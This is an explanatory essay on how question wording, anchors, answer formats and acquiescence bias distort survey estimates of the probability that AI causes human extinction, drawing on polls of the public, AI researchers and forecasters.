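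In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within different periods. It estimated that 9% of the public thought this at least "moderately likely" within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov gave no deadline in a poll the same month, and 44% of respondents called AI at least "somewhat likely" to wipe out humanity.

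The rise from 9% to 22% is good evidence that estimates increase with a longer horizon, since the same organisation asked about both periods in the same poll. The rise from 22% to 44% is harder to attribute to the missing deadline, because the panel and answer options also differed and the questionnaire covered eight other ways for humanity to end. "Somewhat likely" may be easier to agree to than "moderately likely". Rethink Priorities pointed out that YouGov's respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future.

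In its own poll, YouGov also asked about deadlines, though for human extinction from any cause. 18% of Americans thought extinction at least somewhat likely within a decade, and 51% within a millennium. Yet 70% of the same sample thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity when the question gave no deadline. Some of them may have been thinking of a war more than a thousand years away, but that seems unlikely to explain the 19-point gap.

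### When the narrower event seems more probable

An event can't be more probable than another event it requires. Rain on Tuesday afternoon, for example, can't be more likely than rain on Tuesday. Answers in the AI researchers' surveys appear to break this rule.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 edition of a survey by the research group AI Impacts. The participants were 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. To see how much the wording mattered, the team gave each participant only one of three questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Some critics say such questions presuppose danger, but that criticism would apply to all three.

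| Event in the question | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause the catastrophe | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | Not in the survey | Median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 people) |

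If humans fail to control advanced AI and die out as a result, AI advances have caused their extinction. AI advances might also cause extinction in other ways, such as by helping a terrorist who stays in full control of the system. The event in the second row is therefore one case of the event in the first, and its probability should be the same or lower, but its median estimate was twice as high in both years.

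No researcher saw both questions, so none contradicted themselves. But the survey assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have held similar beliefs, apart from chance. In 2023, the two means differed by 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.2, which is a larger gap than chance would usually produce. The 2022 gap of 4.8 points was in the same direction, but the groups were much smaller, so chance alone could have produced it.

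The medians make the effect of naming loss of control look bigger than it was. The median estimate doubled, but the mean rose by only about a fifth. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, so if just over half of a group say 5% or less, a few people moving from 5% to 10% can double the median.

The difference in the third row is in the logical direction. A 100-year deadline makes the event narrower, and the mean was 1.8 points lower with the deadline than without it. A difference that small could be due to chance. Perhaps most researchers thought an AI catastrophe would come within a century or not at all, or those who saw no deadline assumed one of about that length.

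### Why naming a cause can raise an estimate

Tversky and Kahneman had found the same kind of error in 1982, in groups that each judged one version of an event. Some Canadian students estimated the chance that a massive flood somewhere in North America would kill more than 1,000 people in 1983. Others estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that deadly. The second event is one case of the first, yet its average estimate was 3.1%, against 2.2% for any flood. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of very high answers.)

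Professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul made a larger error. One group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a 0.47% chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The invasion made the suspension seem more probable by giving a plausible reason for it, even though it was an additional condition.

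Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. Suppose an AI researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that humans lose control of AI, and a 40% chance of extinction if they do. The chance of extinction through loss of control is then 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. But asking about "extinction through loss of control" brings the 40% to mind, so the researcher may give an answer above 8%.

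They also found that a named cause has more influence when people would not have thought of it on their own. This may be why the effect was modest among AI researchers, most of whom had surely heard of the possibility of losing control of AI. Members of the public might react more strongly, but the survey of researchers didn't test this.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later proposed a general account of such judgments in *Support Theory* (1994). In this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can have different probabilities. A description's support is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of a description A against its alternative B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)), where s stands for support.

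Breaking a description into its parts usually increases its support, because people remember possibilities they had overlooked or give more weight to those the description mentions. Tversky and Koehler call this unpacking. Suppose "AI causes human extinction" has support 1 and "it does not" has support 19, giving a judged probability of 1/20, or 5%. If the question instead lists loss of control, engineered viruses, automated war and any other AI cause, the total support might rise to 2. The judged probability would then be 2/21, or nearly 10%, for the same event.

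Doctors also give a set of possible diagnoses a higher total probability when some of them are named. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. One group saw two named diagnoses and put the chance of "none of the above" at 50%. The other group's list named three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and their estimates for those three plus "none of the above" came to 69%. Their estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

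In another of their experiments, each of 52 doctors estimated the chance of one of four outcomes for a heart attack patient, from dying in hospital to living for more than ten years. The patient could have only one of these outcomes, but the average estimates added up to 164%. When medical students judged only two possibilities, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages added up to 99%. People therefore overestimate an outcome's chance when the question leaves several alternatives unnamed, not simply because they are asked about it.

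Unpacking the alternative can therefore lower an estimate, as it did for gastroenteritis, and this may explain another oddity in the survey of AI researchers. In a separate question, Grace and colleagues asked participants to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among several good and bad long-run impacts on humanity. Participants gave "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example, a mean of 9%. The direct question about extinction or severe disempowerment had a mean of 16.2%, even though that category looks no broader. Seeing the good outcomes listed alongside the bad ones may have reminded researchers of how else things could go, though having to make the figures add up to 100% may also have lowered their estimates.

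Unpacking a category into examples doesn't always raise estimates of its probability. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that listing typical examples had no effect on a category's judged probability, while listing unusual ones lowered it. They suggest that people already judge a category by its typical members, so unusual examples distract them from typical ones. A pollster who illustrated "AI catastrophe" with a factory that turns the planet into paperclips might therefore get lower estimates than one who gave no example.

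### Concern about one cause and about all causes

YouGov's April 2023 poll roughly tests the same idea on the general public. Before the questionnaire mentioned any specific cause, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. When later questions named causes, 46% were concerned about AI ending humanity, 52% about climate change, 53% about a pandemic, and 66% each about nuclear weapons and world war. YouGov attributes the pattern to the conjunction fallacy, the same error people made when judging the flood and the Soviet invasion.

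One advantage of this test over the researcher survey is that the same 1,000 people answered both kinds of question. At least 23% of them must have said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race after saying they were not concerned, or not sure, about the human race ending. YouGov also did not ask people how concerned they were about a cause they had called impossible. If this affected the totals for named causes, it should have lowered them.

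But the poll measured concern rather than probability. A person might be concerned about nuclear weapons because they could destroy cities, and report that concern even when the question is about extinction. The general question also always came first, so someone reminded of nuclear war by a later question might have answered the general one differently if it had come last. Concern about extinction from AI was only 3 points higher than concern about extinction in general. That difference is too small to support a conclusion, so the poll's evidence for unpacking comes almost entirely from the older dangers.

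### Is a rough meaning good enough?

Pollsters who object to precise definitions have a reasonable case. Most people have never worked out how extinction differs from permanent disempowerment. When asked about AI and the end of humanity, they may all have roughly the same thing in mind, a disaster for everyone, and report how likely that feels. If so, a longer definition would make the question more tiring without making the answers more informative, and some respondents would skip the definition or give up.

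Some of the evidence supports this view. "Go extinct" and "be wiped out" produced similar answers, and the AI researchers' medians were 5% or 10% whichever question they saw. In the rain study, people who disagreed about what the forecast meant would have behaved in much the same way. Gigerenzer and his co-authors asked them how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. Those who read the forecast correctly said 56% on average, those who thought the percentage referred to time said 54%, and those who thought it referred to the region said 51%.

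Careful definitions don't guarantee careful reading. A survey of AI researchers defined two similar milestones at length. The first was when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the second was when they could do every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching the first by 2047 and the second only by 2116. The questions differed in other ways too. For instance, participants considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before the second milestone. Still, the 69-year gap between researchers' answers suggests that a detailed definition may do little to help members of the public interpret a survey question.

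The case for leaving questions vague is weaker for deadlines, since respondents clearly noticed the difference between 10 and 50 years, and adding "by 2050" takes only two words. Vagueness also matters less in a rain forecast than in most questions, because an umbrella is useful whether the rain is uncertain, brief or local. Someone who fears human extinction may want quite different things from governments than someone who fears that people will live comfortably but without power, and a single probability of "disaster" would hide that difference.

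If respondents have only a rough idea of disaster in mind and would give the same answer for extinction, dictatorship and economic collapse, that answer can't be reported in headlines as the chance of extinction. A vague question would save respondents some effort but measure only a general expectation of disaster, and the pollster should say so.

A split-sample experiment could settle much of the argument. One group would estimate the chance that AI "leads to disaster for everyone", a second the chance that it causes human extinction by 2100, and a third the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control by 2100. Everyone would then read the same short descriptions of possible futures, such as a pandemic that kills 90% of people or a comfortable world run by machines, and say which ones counted as the event they had been asked about. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points,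 each group would need about 1,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in means.

Similar averages would not prove the pollsters right, because different misreadings can cancel out. Respondents who saw the same wording would also have to agree about which futures counted. Two people could both answer 20% even if one counted only extinction and the other also counted the comfortable world. The experiment should also record how many people in each group gave up or answered "don't know", because without those figures the extra burden of a precise question is only a guess.

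## Anchors and answer formats

Even a question that defines its event precisely can push people towards particular numbers through anchors and answer formats. An anchor is a number that people see before answering and that pulls their answers towards it. The answer format, such as a text box, a slider, a list of ranges, a percentage or "1 in X", can make some numbers easier to give than others. In one survey about human extinction, a new format and a list of example probabilities together cut the median estimate by a factor of 750,000.

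### The wheel of fortune

Tversky and Kahneman published the standard demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, then asked for their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

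One measure of the effect is the gap between the answers divided by the gap between the anchors, which here is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36. It would be 0 if people ignored the anchor and 1 if they repeated it.

People may also change their estimates because a number gives them useful information. Suppose a woman puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40%, hears that the median AI researcher says 5%, and lowers her estimate to 25%. She may have been anchored by the figure, or she may have learned from it, since the researchers know more about AI than she does. Her shift alone can't show which. Varying the source of the figure would help, because information should move people more when it comes from someone who knows the subject, whereas an anchor can work even when it is a random number from a spun wheel.

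People can also treat the answer options as a hint about what is normal. In 1985, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. Among respondents whose options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16% reported watching for more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% among those whose lowest option was "up to two and a half hours". Respondents apparently assumed that the middle of the list described an average viewer and placed themselves in relation to it. This is often reasonable, since a pollster who knows the subject would normally centre the options on common answers. On a question about AI, though, a 10% chance of extinction would look extreme on a list that ended at "over 10%" and almost negligible on one that went up in steps of 20 points.

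*Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main explanations for anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. Someone who has just considered whether the chance of extinction is above or below 30% might work down to 15%, the first figure that seems plausible, while someone who started at 1% might stop at 4%. Another explanation is selective recall. To judge whether 30% is too high, people think of reasons why it might be right, and those reasons are still on their minds when they give their own estimate.

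Anchors may instead distort how people use the probability scale. After thinking about 1%, a person may see 10% as a large number and so use a smaller figure to express the same sense of danger. The anchor then changes the person's answer but not their belief. Some people may also take the anchor as a hint from the researcher, though this is a poor explanation when they know it is random.

The anchoring effect replicates well. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated four anchoring tests in 36 samples and found larger effects than the original study had. Holm and colleagues also cite a review of many experiments, which found a robust effect even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. A separate review of experiments on how much people will pay for things found more moderate effects. These were larger in early studies than in recent ones, and typically smaller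 when the anchor was openly random.

### Anchors in surveys

Experiments on recessions are closer to the AI question than the wheel experiment is, because participants estimate the probability of a future event. In *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025) used anchors to change people's beliefs without giving them false information. In July 2024, they asked 1,012 Israelis whether the chance of a recession that quarter was higher or lower than a given figure, and then had them set a slider to their own estimate. People who had seen 40% answered only 3.5 percentage points higher than people who had seen 5%. In a new sample with anchors of 10% and 80%, the gap was 16 points. Divided by the distance between the anchors, as for the wheel, the gaps were 0.10 and 0.23.

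To find out why the first pair of anchors had worked so badly, the researchers showed each of 1,030 more people one of 51 anchors between 0% and 100%. Average estimates ranged from about 42% to 63%, but any anchor up to 40% produced an average of roughly 43%. Anchors between 40% and 55% mattered most, and these were close to what people would have said anyway. If the same is true of estimates about AI, quoting a figure of 5% would do little to change the estimates of an audience that already leans towards 50%.

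When 895 of the participants answered again about nine days later, this time without an anchor, the gap was still 4.7 points. This suggests that the anchors had changed what people believed, as selective recall would predict, and not just how they used the slider. However, part of the effect may have been a lingering readiness to give high numbers. People who had seen the high anchor also gave higher percentages when asked about unemployment, including their own, but the anchor did not make them more pessimistic when they chose between worded options about unemployment and household finances.

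Holm and colleagues tested whether anchoring depends on the form of the answer. They asked 732 people online about the price of a hotel room in Rome. Most were first asked whether the average price was above or below an anchor of either $134 or $546. Some then estimated the average, while others described the whole distribution of prices. The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups was 2.4 times as large when people gave only an average. Anchors also narrowed the distributions, so people who had seen one seemed more certain about prices than people who had not. Asking for one p(doom) figure resembles asking for a single average, the format with the stronger anchoring effect, but the result may not carry over from hotel prices to extinction risk.

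An anchor for one danger can affect estimates for others. In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of about 40 causes. As a starting point, the researchers told some people that motor vehicle accidents killed about 50,000 and others that electrocution killed about 1,000. Both figures were accurate, but people given the larger one gave higher estimates for most of the other causes. The two groups still ranked the causes in much the same order.

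*Anchoring Effects in the Elicitation of Multidimensional Beliefs* (Lergetporer, Rittmannsberger and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a 2017 survey in which 3,942 German adults estimated government spending in five areas. Respondents given no figure put education at €25 billion and social security at €55 billion, on average. The true figures were €95 billion and €227 billion. Learning the true figure for social security raised people's estimates for all the other areas, and learning the much smaller figure for defence lowered most of them. Respondents' ranking of the areas by spending hardly changed.

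These true figures did not make people more accurate overall. The figures for education and social security brought estimates for large budgets closer to the truth, but people overestimated the small budgets so much that their total error grew. A pollster who quoted an expert's probability of nuclear war could similarly shift respondents' estimates for AI catastrophe, even if the figure was sound and respondents still ranked the two dangers in the same order.

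### Five per cent or 1 in 15 million

The most striking result on extinction comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, and 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) and 80 experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes and debated them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found the experts more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. The experts' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 6%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 3%. The superforecasters' medians were 1% and 0.38%.

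The institute put similar questions to 912 college graduates from the general public. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, both between the experts' and the superforecasters' medians. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director joked that his first thought was that they could simply have asked random people on the internet.

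The researchers then went back to the same group and asked a different question. They first showed respondents about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then estimated the chance of each catastrophe by filling in the X in "1 in X".

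| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 15,000,000 / 20 = 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 30,000,000 / 50 = 600,000 |

A change of mind can't plausibly explain ratios like these. In the second set of answers, human extinction by 2100 is 50 times less likely than one person being killed by lightning. It is hard to believe that people who had recently said 5% were at all convinced of this.

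The second figure, 1 in 15 million, isn't obviously better either. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which implies a natural extinction risk of roughly 1 in 13,000 over 78 years. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so their natural risk is probably lower. But 1 in 15 million is more than a thousand times lower than the mammal-based estimate, even though it is supposed to include nuclear war, engineered viruses and AI.

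As with causes of death and German budgets, the estimates changed a lot but their relative sizes stayed roughly the same. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey (2% out of 5%) and 50% in the second. A survey like this may therefore show something about which dangers people consider larger, even if it shows very little about how large they think any of them is.

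The medians may also make the public's reaction look more uniform than it was. If 80 people in a hypothetical sample of 100 answered 1 in 30 million and the other 20 answered 1 in 10, the mean would be 2%, but the median would still be 1 in 30 million and would not reflect the minority's alarm.

### The format or the examples?

The institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so this result is not proof of anchoring, though readers often treat it that way. The institute also asked the same people again, and some of them may have guessed that the researchers thought their first answers were too high. The comparison shows that these changes together had a very large effect, but not how much each contributed.

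There is some evidence that the examples affected people's answers. Karger says that when the institute later removed the rarest events from the list and asked the public again, several people chose the lowest probability they were shown. They may have been badly calibrated, or they may have meant "as low as possible". If they meant the latter, their estimates of extinction risk depended largely on which rare events the researchers had included.

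The format could matter too. People usually see percentages in elections and weather forecasts, where most figures are between 5% and 95%, and see "1 in X" used for lotteries and freak accidents. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a risk as smaller when it is described as a 5% chance than when they are told it will affect 1 in 20 people. If "1 in 20" sounds worse than "5%", someone trying to describe a modest danger would choose a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format. But this effect seems unlikely to account for a factor of 600,000.

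The percentage format also did not prevent very small answers. The public's median estimate for extinction from AI was 2% by 2100 but 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, by 2030. At least half of respondents could evidently use percentages to say that something was nearly impossible.

Readers discussing the results online have suggested a way to separate the effect of the examples from that of the answer format. One group would see the same examples as before, but with probabilities written as percentages (50% for the coin, 0.0003% for lightning and 0.00001% for the newborn president), and would answer with a percentage. Another would see only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five or a death in a car accident, and would answer in the form "1 in X". If the examples were responsible for the drop, the first group should give tiny percentages for AI and the second should stay near 2%. If the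 format was responsible, the results should be the other way round.

Groups who see no examples would be a useful addition. All the respondents should be new to the subject, because a person's earlier answer might itself act as an anchor.

Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explain that people tend either to ignore very unlikely events or, once asked about them, to give them too much weight. The institute planned to test whether good forecasters can reliably tell a probability of 0.001% from one of 0.000001%. By September 2024, a team led by Pavel Atanasov had collected a few hundred people's forecasts. Karger said that some ways of asking about small probabilities were producing more accurate answers than others, but did not know whether that early result would hold up.

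Karger tried one of these methods on the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. Karger then mentioned that the chance of death by lightning was about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning, and changed the answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. The lightning figure did more than pull the estimate towards it, since Rodriguez had a good reason to go past it. But Rodriguez could compare stings with lightning because both kill people every year, and there is no such record for extinction.

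Even people who follow AI closely may not treat percentages as exact quantities. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. New York Times podcasters asked her how likely AI was to cause human extinction. As Karger recalls it, she professed optimism, said the chance was not zero, and suggested "maybe like 15%". That may have seemed suitably low next to the 50% or 90% that others had given, but it is a very high chance of everyone dying.

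### When 50% means "I don't know"

Percentages cause a different problem at the middle of the scale. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in 1999 that many people who answer 50% mean something closer to "I have no idea" than "as likely as not", much as people say "it's fifty-fifty" when they don't know. This produces a spike in answers at exactly 50, and the effect is stronger when people have to come up with a number themselves than when they see a marked scale.

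Answers of 50% distort the average most when the true probability is low. In a large American survey in the late 1990s, teenagers put their chance of dying within a year at almost 20% on average, although the actual rate was below 0.1%. Many had answered 50%, though they presumably didn't think they were as likely to die as to survive.

Suppose 1,000 people answer a question about extinction from AI. 800 have some view and answer 5%, while the other 200 have no idea and answer 50%. The mean is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%, nearly three times the answer given by those with a view. The median is still 5%, so a large difference between the mean and the median is a reason to look for a spike at 50%. Some people who answer 50% do think the chances are even, so removing all of those answers would be a mistake. A "don't know" option helps to separate these people from those who have no idea.

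Typing "1 in 2" is a less natural way to express ignorance than typing 50, which might be another reason the answers to the two versions of the institute's question differed. It can't be the main reason, because if half of the respondents had typed 50, the first version's median would have been far above 5%.

### Ranges and midpoints

A question with ranges is easier to answer than an open one, but researchers then have to turn the ranges back into numbers. They often use the midpoint, so everyone who ticks "0–20%" counts as 10%. This assumes that the estimates in each range are spread evenly around its midpoint, which is a poor assumption when many people think the risk is close to zero.

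In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 60 put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, 30 put it at 10% and 10 put it at 50%. The table gives the averages an analyst would report from three formats if everyone answered honestly and the format didn't influence their beliefs.

| Answer format | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | 8.1% | 0.1% |
| Under 5%, 5–20%, then steps of 20 points | 10.3% | 2.5% |
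| Five equal ranges of 20 points | 14% | 10% |

The same beliefs produce a median of 0.1% or 10%, depending only on where the lowest answer range ends. Reporting the median instead of the mean, the usual remedy for extreme answers, would not help here because the median is distorted even more than the mean.

An analyst using midpoints would record 2.5% for anyone in the Harvard audience who chose the lowest range, "Under 5%". If that person thought the chance was one in a million, the recorded figure would be 25,000 times their actual estimate. Narrower ranges at the bottom would reduce this error, but they would also suggest that tiny answers were normal if respondents read the list as Schwarz's television viewers apparently did.

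Sliders and buttons also affect people's answers. A slider's starting position may act as an anchor, and a slider that moves in whole points can't record 0.1%. AI Impacts found that people gave lower probabilities with buttons than with other ways of answering.

### Asking for a date instead of a probability

In many forecasting questions, researchers give a date and ask for a probability, such as the chance of an event by 2050. In others, they give a probability and ask for a date, such as the year by which the event has a 50% chance of happening. Both formats measure the same beliefs, so someone who thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening by 2060 should answer "50%" when given 2060 and "2060" when given 50%.

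People often don't answer so consistently. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that AI researchers gave different forecasts for future AI milestones depending on which kind of question they were asked. The fixed-date version generally led to later forecasts. Earlier studies of forecasting had found similar differences but did not clearly show which version was more accurate.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, put both versions to 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. The event was the existence of an AI system with subjective experience, meaning one that perceives or feels things from its own point of view. As with extinction, few people have a ready-made probability for this.

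| Group | Medians with the date fixed | Medians with the probability fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 25% by 2034, 70% by 2100 | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2100 |
| US public | 30% by 2034, 60% by 2100 | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the two versions in the dates at which the curves reached 50%. But the public's unadjusted answers for later dates clearly conflict. People who saw fixed dates gave a 60% chance by 2100, while those who saw fixed probabilities gave 2075 as the year by which the chance would reach 90%.

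The likely reason is that people who saw fixed probabilities could not answer "never". When asked separately, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. That person can't consistently give more than a 75% chance that AI will have it by any year, so no year is a correct answer for 90%. The researchers' median for "never" was 10%, and their two answers for 2100, 70% and 90%, conflict less.

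This problem would be much worse for a question about catastrophe. Someone who puts the total chance of extinction from AI at 5% cannot truthfully name a year by which the chance reaches 50%. A survey that required a year would wrongly record them as expecting extinction and being unsure only about when. Asking for the probability by a fixed date is therefore safer for events that may never happen, provided the answer format allows small probabilities.

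### Quoting an expert before the question

Pollsters and speakers often give an expert's estimate before asking for the audience's own. There is a good case for this, because most people have never studied the subject, and someone with no idea how likely extinction is may simply type 50. If AI researchers have thought about the question for longer, it would be odd to ignore them. Doctors likewise quote the success rate of an operation to patients, and we don't usually object that this anchors them.

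A doctor can count previous operations, but the experts on extinction disagree with one another. A communicator could quote the AI researchers' 5% median or their 16.2% mean, the superforecasters' 0.38%, or Hubinger's figure of above 10%. By quoting only one of these, the communicator can influence people's estimates without saying anything false.

The audience may also give the figure more weight than it deserves. During the tournament, one expert defended a forecast by citing the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and a superforecaster objected that this was only one philosopher's opinion. A survey respondent with ten seconds to answer probably won't raise that objection. In the recession experiment, people's estimates moved by 16 points even though they had no expert to defer to.

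A split-sample experiment could measure how much of the shift comes from learning. One group would give an estimate without seeing a number. The second would watch a computer pick 5% at random, consider whether the chance was above or below that figure, and then give an estimate. The third would answer the same questions after being told that 5% was the researchers' median. If the groups averaged 30%, 26% and 20%, anchoring would account for about 4 points and learning from the researchers' median for another 6. Openly random anchors tend to have weaker effects, so the 4 points might underestimate anchoring.

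Even if much of the anchor's effect came from the experts' authority, the poll would not measure independent opinion. If journalists then reported that the public agreed with the experts, that agreement would be partly a result of the public having heard the experts' estimates.

### Do experts resist?

Experts might be less vulnerable because they already have an estimate. In a discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute argued that most of the tournament's experts had considered the subject beforehand, so the way they were asked had less room to affect their answers. Superforecasters should also be more comfortable with probabilities than the public is. Karger and colleagues found that four months of argument, with rewards for persuasive explanations, did not materially change either side's views, so a few facts about lightning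 seem unlikely to change them.

An opponent's argument is easy to notice and reject, but the influence of an answer format may go unnoticed. AI researchers gave different forecasts when asked for the probability of an event by a given date than when asked for the date by which it would reach a given probability. Their median estimate was also higher when the question named loss of control as the cause of catastrophe. In a 1987 experiment, estate agents toured a house and saw an asking price that the researchers had made up. Their valuations followed that price almost as closely as students' valuations did, yet the agents denied that it had influenced them.

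The tournament's participants also saw any earlier expert estimates in their background material, which may have anchored their answers. Between the first round and the last, the experts' median for extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The experts may have found the sceptics' arguments persuasive, moved towards the lower estimates around them, or reacted to the news. Many experts also dropped out during the tournament, which could have changed their median.

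The wording could matter in practice even if it affected experts far less than the public. Suppose the "1 in X" question with its list of rare events lowered the experts' answers by a factor of 1,000, which is about 600 times smaller than the factor for the public. Their 3% would become 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000, which would be much harder to use as an argument for urgent action. When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not yet asked the experts or the superforecasters that version of the question.

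## Agreement bias and leading wording

Instead of asking for a percentage, many pollsters show people a statement and ask whether they agree. Most people find this easier, but some agree with a statement whatever it says. This tendency, known as acquiescence, can make a claim about AI look popular even if the opposite claim would look popular too.

Suppose four people agree that "AI threatens humanity's survival". Ana believes it, and would have disagreed if the statement had said that AI does not. Ben would have agreed with either version, a tendency called acquiescence. Carla was satisficing, which means giving the first acceptable answer rather than looking for the best one. She clicked "somewhat agree" because it was near the top of the list, and would have clicked "somewhat disagree" if that had come first. Dev had no view until he read the pollster's introduction, which described AI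 as a growing danger. Wording like this, which presupposes or favours one answer, is called leading wording.

Reversing the statement would expose Ben's habit, and shuffling the answer options would expose Carla's. Neither change would reveal the introduction's influence on Dev, who would have read it in every version.

Satisficing can also cause acquiescence. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, describes a weak and a strong form of satisficing. Weak satisficers go through all four steps of answering a question, but carelessly. Most people begin by looking for reasons a statement might be true, so those who tire early have thought only of reasons to agree. Strong satisficers skip recall and judgment, and may agree just to be polite.

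Krosnick's review combines several kinds of evidence for acquiescence. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. In seven studies that covered both a statement and its reverse, 22% agreed with both and 10% disagreed with both. Mixed feelings or misreading may explain some of these answers, but they should have produced about as many double disagreements as double agreements. Krosnick puts the average effect at about 10%, and finds similar effects for true/false and yes/no questions.

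In 1981, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser summarised three explanations for acquiescence. Some people may be agreeable by nature, some may defer to researchers of higher status, and some may agree as a shortcut when they don't know what to say. Krosnick finds most support for the shortcut. People acquiesce more when a question is difficult, when they are tired, and when they answer by phone rather than face to face. Acquiescence is only weakly linked to personality, and about half the studies of social status found no link. However, people who consider a topic unimportant do not acquiesce more than others, which doesn't fit the shortcut explanation. Still, few people have worked out whether AI threatens human survival, so there is reason to expect acquiescence on that question.

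### Political rumours and their opposites

Hill and Roberts provide more recent evidence in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected 2025). In six surveys between 2016 and 2021, they asked thousands of people in the United States and China 53 questions about rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts. Each respondent saw either the original question or its reverse, chosen at random. For example, some judged whether "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and others whether "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump".

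If people responded only to the content, the share who agreed with a statement would equal the share who disagreed with its reverse. The share who agreed was larger for 52 of the 53 questions, though sometimes only slightly. The table shows four of the American results.

| Statement, in paraphrase | Agreed with it | Disagreed with its reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FBI director told Congress about new Clinton emails in October 2016 | 64% | 22% | 42 points |
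| Presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat | 80% | 52% | 28 points |
| Trump refused to say in the third debate whether he would concede | 53% | 32% | 21 points |
| Ordinary people sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes count | 24% | 12% | 12 points |

Acquiescence can therefore make the public look more democratic or better informed, as well as more credulous. The gaps were generally larger in China, perhaps because many of the rumours were about American politics and so unfamiliar there. Paying people for correct answers did not remove the effect. Asking for a probability instead of "true" or "false" did not remove it either, which suggests that answers about the percentage chance of an AI catastrophe might also be affected.

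The size of the effect depends on who takes the survey. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, noticed that the survey company had recorded the education of 14 respondents as −3105, its code for "none of the above". Without those 14 people, one of the original findings reversed, and the most educated respondents seemed the most prone to acquiescence. This contradicted decades of research, so Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025. The average gap was 12 points on the same online platform, compared with 15 in the original data, but only 5 points on a higher-quality panel, where education made no difference.

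They concluded that the odd result came from inattentive and fraudulent respondents, some of whom had probably invented their degrees. Questions designed to catch inattentive people did not fully solve the problem. Hill and Roberts accepted the correction but stood by their main finding. The new experiments support that finding, although the effect may be much smaller among careful respondents.

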